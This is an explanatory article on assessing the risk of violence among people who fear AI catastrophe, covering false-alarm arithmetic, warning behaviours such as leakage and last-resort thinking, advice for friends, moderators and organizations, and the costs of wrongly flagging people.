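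Reporting leakage probably prevents some attacks. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found that leakage was significantly more common in the averted cases. The researchers caution that some of the students who did attack may have told people who never reported it. Plots that nobody hears about are also the hardest to stop, so the comparison can't show how many attacks reporting would have prevented.

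### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a million people are strongly worried about AI and ten of them will one day attack someone. That is a pessimistic assumption, since only one clear case is known so far. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of future attackers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which is better than either tool managed on known cases. If police tested all million people:

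- The test would flag 90% of the 10 attackers, which is 9 people.
- It would also flag 5% of the other 999,990, which is about 50,000 people.
- The chance that a flagged person was a future attacker would be 9 in 50,009, or about 1 in 5,600.

A flagged person would be about 18 times as likely to attack as an average member of the million, so a flag would be informative. But if each case took one working day to check, 200 investigators would need a year to check everyone flagged, and they would still miss one attacker. Even a test that wrongly flagged only one person in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms while catching nine attackers.

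The sum changes when assessors test only people whom someone has already reported. Suppose friends, relatives and moderators report five of the ten future attackers, along with varying numbers of harmless people:

| People tested | Attackers among them | Attackers flagged (average) | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (everyone) | 10 | 9 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
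| 10,000 reported | 5 | 4.5 | 500 | 1 in 112 |
| 1,000 reported | 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 1 in 12 |
| 100 reported | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | about 1 in 2 |

The test is the same in every row. The results improve because the people who made the reports have already ruled out nearly everyone. But the test now misses more than half of the attackers, mostly because nobody reported them.

The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because people who get reported have usually done something alarming and are harder to tell apart from attackers. The LATERAN-IT figures fit this situation better, since the comparison group consisted of people the police already suspected. With those error rates, 1,000 reports would lead to about four flagged attackers and 100 flagged innocent people, or one attacker in every 24 people flagged.

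Reports also help only if they describe the right warning signs. Britain's Prevent programme asks teachers and other public employees to report signs of radicalization, which it doesn't define clearly. Bastiaens and colleagues note that only 5% of the people referred in 2016 and 2017 needed its support scheme, Channel. If people began reporting friends merely for expecting extinction from AI, the group reported would soon resemble the original million.

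### When talk of a last chance is ordinary

Last-resort behaviour is hard to recognize among people who fear AI catastrophe. In a fuller definition from Meloy and colleagues, reproduced by the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, a person declares, in words or actions, that there is no alternative to violence and that its consequences are justified. A loss in love or work often sets this off. But campaigners who have never considered violence may also say that time is running out, or that this year is humanity's last chance to act. Even the post about being "close to midnight" that was linked to the Altman suspect would not have stood out much among such statements.

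An assessor therefore has to find out what the person thinks is the last resort. Someone who calls a treaty the last chance is still talking about politics. It is much more worrying if someone says that politics is finished, only violence remains, and they have to be the one to commit it.

In the survey by Almond and colleagues, last-resort feelings had almost no correlation with planning an attack among people who stayed nonviolent (0.15), but the two often went together among those who became violent (0.48). The researchers compared 28 pairs of behaviours, and the two groups clearly differed only on this one. Despair is common and usually harmless on its own, but it needs an immediate response when the person is also preparing an attack.

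Two other warning behaviours, fixation and bursts of energy, are also much weaker signs in this community. AI safety researchers think about one danger all day because it is their job, and campaigners may show a burst of energy before any protest or vote. *The concept of leakage in threat assessment* (2011) defines fixation as an "increasingly pathological preoccupation", so the useful sign is deterioration, such as when someone stops working or sleeping and drops friends who disagree.

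The behaviours that remain informative are those that ordinary campaigning doesn't involve, such as praising people who have attacked others, taking an interest in where an executive lives, trying to get a weapon, hitting someone for the first time, and talking about hurting a particular person. A change in someone's behaviour is also more informative than how strange they seem to outsiders. These conclusions are partly inference, because researchers have tested the warning behaviours mainly on other kinds of attackers.

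### What friends, moderators and organizations can do

A friend who hears something alarming can start by asking what the person meant and whether they are thinking of hurting themselves or anyone else. Studies have found no sign that asking about suicide plants the idea, though researchers haven't shown the same for violence. The friend can also get the person to a doctor, make sure they aren't alone, or persuade them to take a break from the news. Promising secrecy is unwise.

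If the person has named a target, started preparing or tried to get a weapon, the friend should call the police and not investigate or confront the person alone. If the person seems to be in crisis but hasn't threatened anyone, a doctor or a crisis line (988 in the United States) is usually a better first call.

Moderators should save a worrying post before deleting it, since investigators may need the exact words and the date. Banning the writer can isolate them, as expulsion from a group can, so it is worth contacting them privately first.

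Organizations can decide in advance who receives such reports and which outside clinician or threat assessor that person will call. They can also tell members that they will pass on threats and preparations for violence but not opinions, however bleak. AlterNet reports that major AI companies are hiring national security and counter-terrorism experts. Those experts can protect staff, but a protester worried about a friend may not want to call the security department of the company they are protesting. An independent contact whom both campaigners and companies trust might hear about such cases earlier.

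The evidence for intervention is encouraging but indirect. The US Department of Justice, summarizing the FBI study, says that lone attacks are difficult to predict but may be preventable if people recognize and report concerning behaviour early. In a 2012 randomized trial in 40 Virginia schools, Dewey Cornell and colleagues found that if a school had trained staff in threat assessment, students who made threats were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to get a long suspension. Attacks are too rare for a trial of that size to show whether the training prevented any.

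In 2010 David James and colleagues described 100 people referred to Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, where police and psychiatric nurses deal with people obsessed with public figures. Eighty-six had a psychotic illness, and most of the 100 went into hospital or received other psychiatric care. Staff then lowered their level of concern in about four-fifths of cases. The staff were judging their own work without a comparison group, but many of these people clearly needed treatment whether or not they would ever have hurt anyone.

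### What false alarms cost

Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues point out that overestimating someone's risk can lead to surveillance, stigma, longer sentences and programmes that do more harm than good, while underestimating it can lead to new victims. They found almost no direct evidence of how often risk assessment tools raise false alarms in real use.

In a small community, someone rumoured to be dangerous could lose their job, home and friends at once. People who expect to be reported for despair may also hide it from those who could help. These harms, along with the risk of a backlash, are reasons not to monitor everyone who fears AI catastrophe. Bastiaens and colleagues warn against blanket surveillance even of people who make vague threats.

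Meloy told Justice Trends that assessors must respect privacy, but that the law usually lets an imminent risk of violence override it. Most reports will concern a much less certain risk, and the response should be milder when the evidence is weak. If one flagged person in 24 would go on to attack someone, a conversation and an offer of help would do little harm to the other 23, but arrest or dismissal would harm them greatly.
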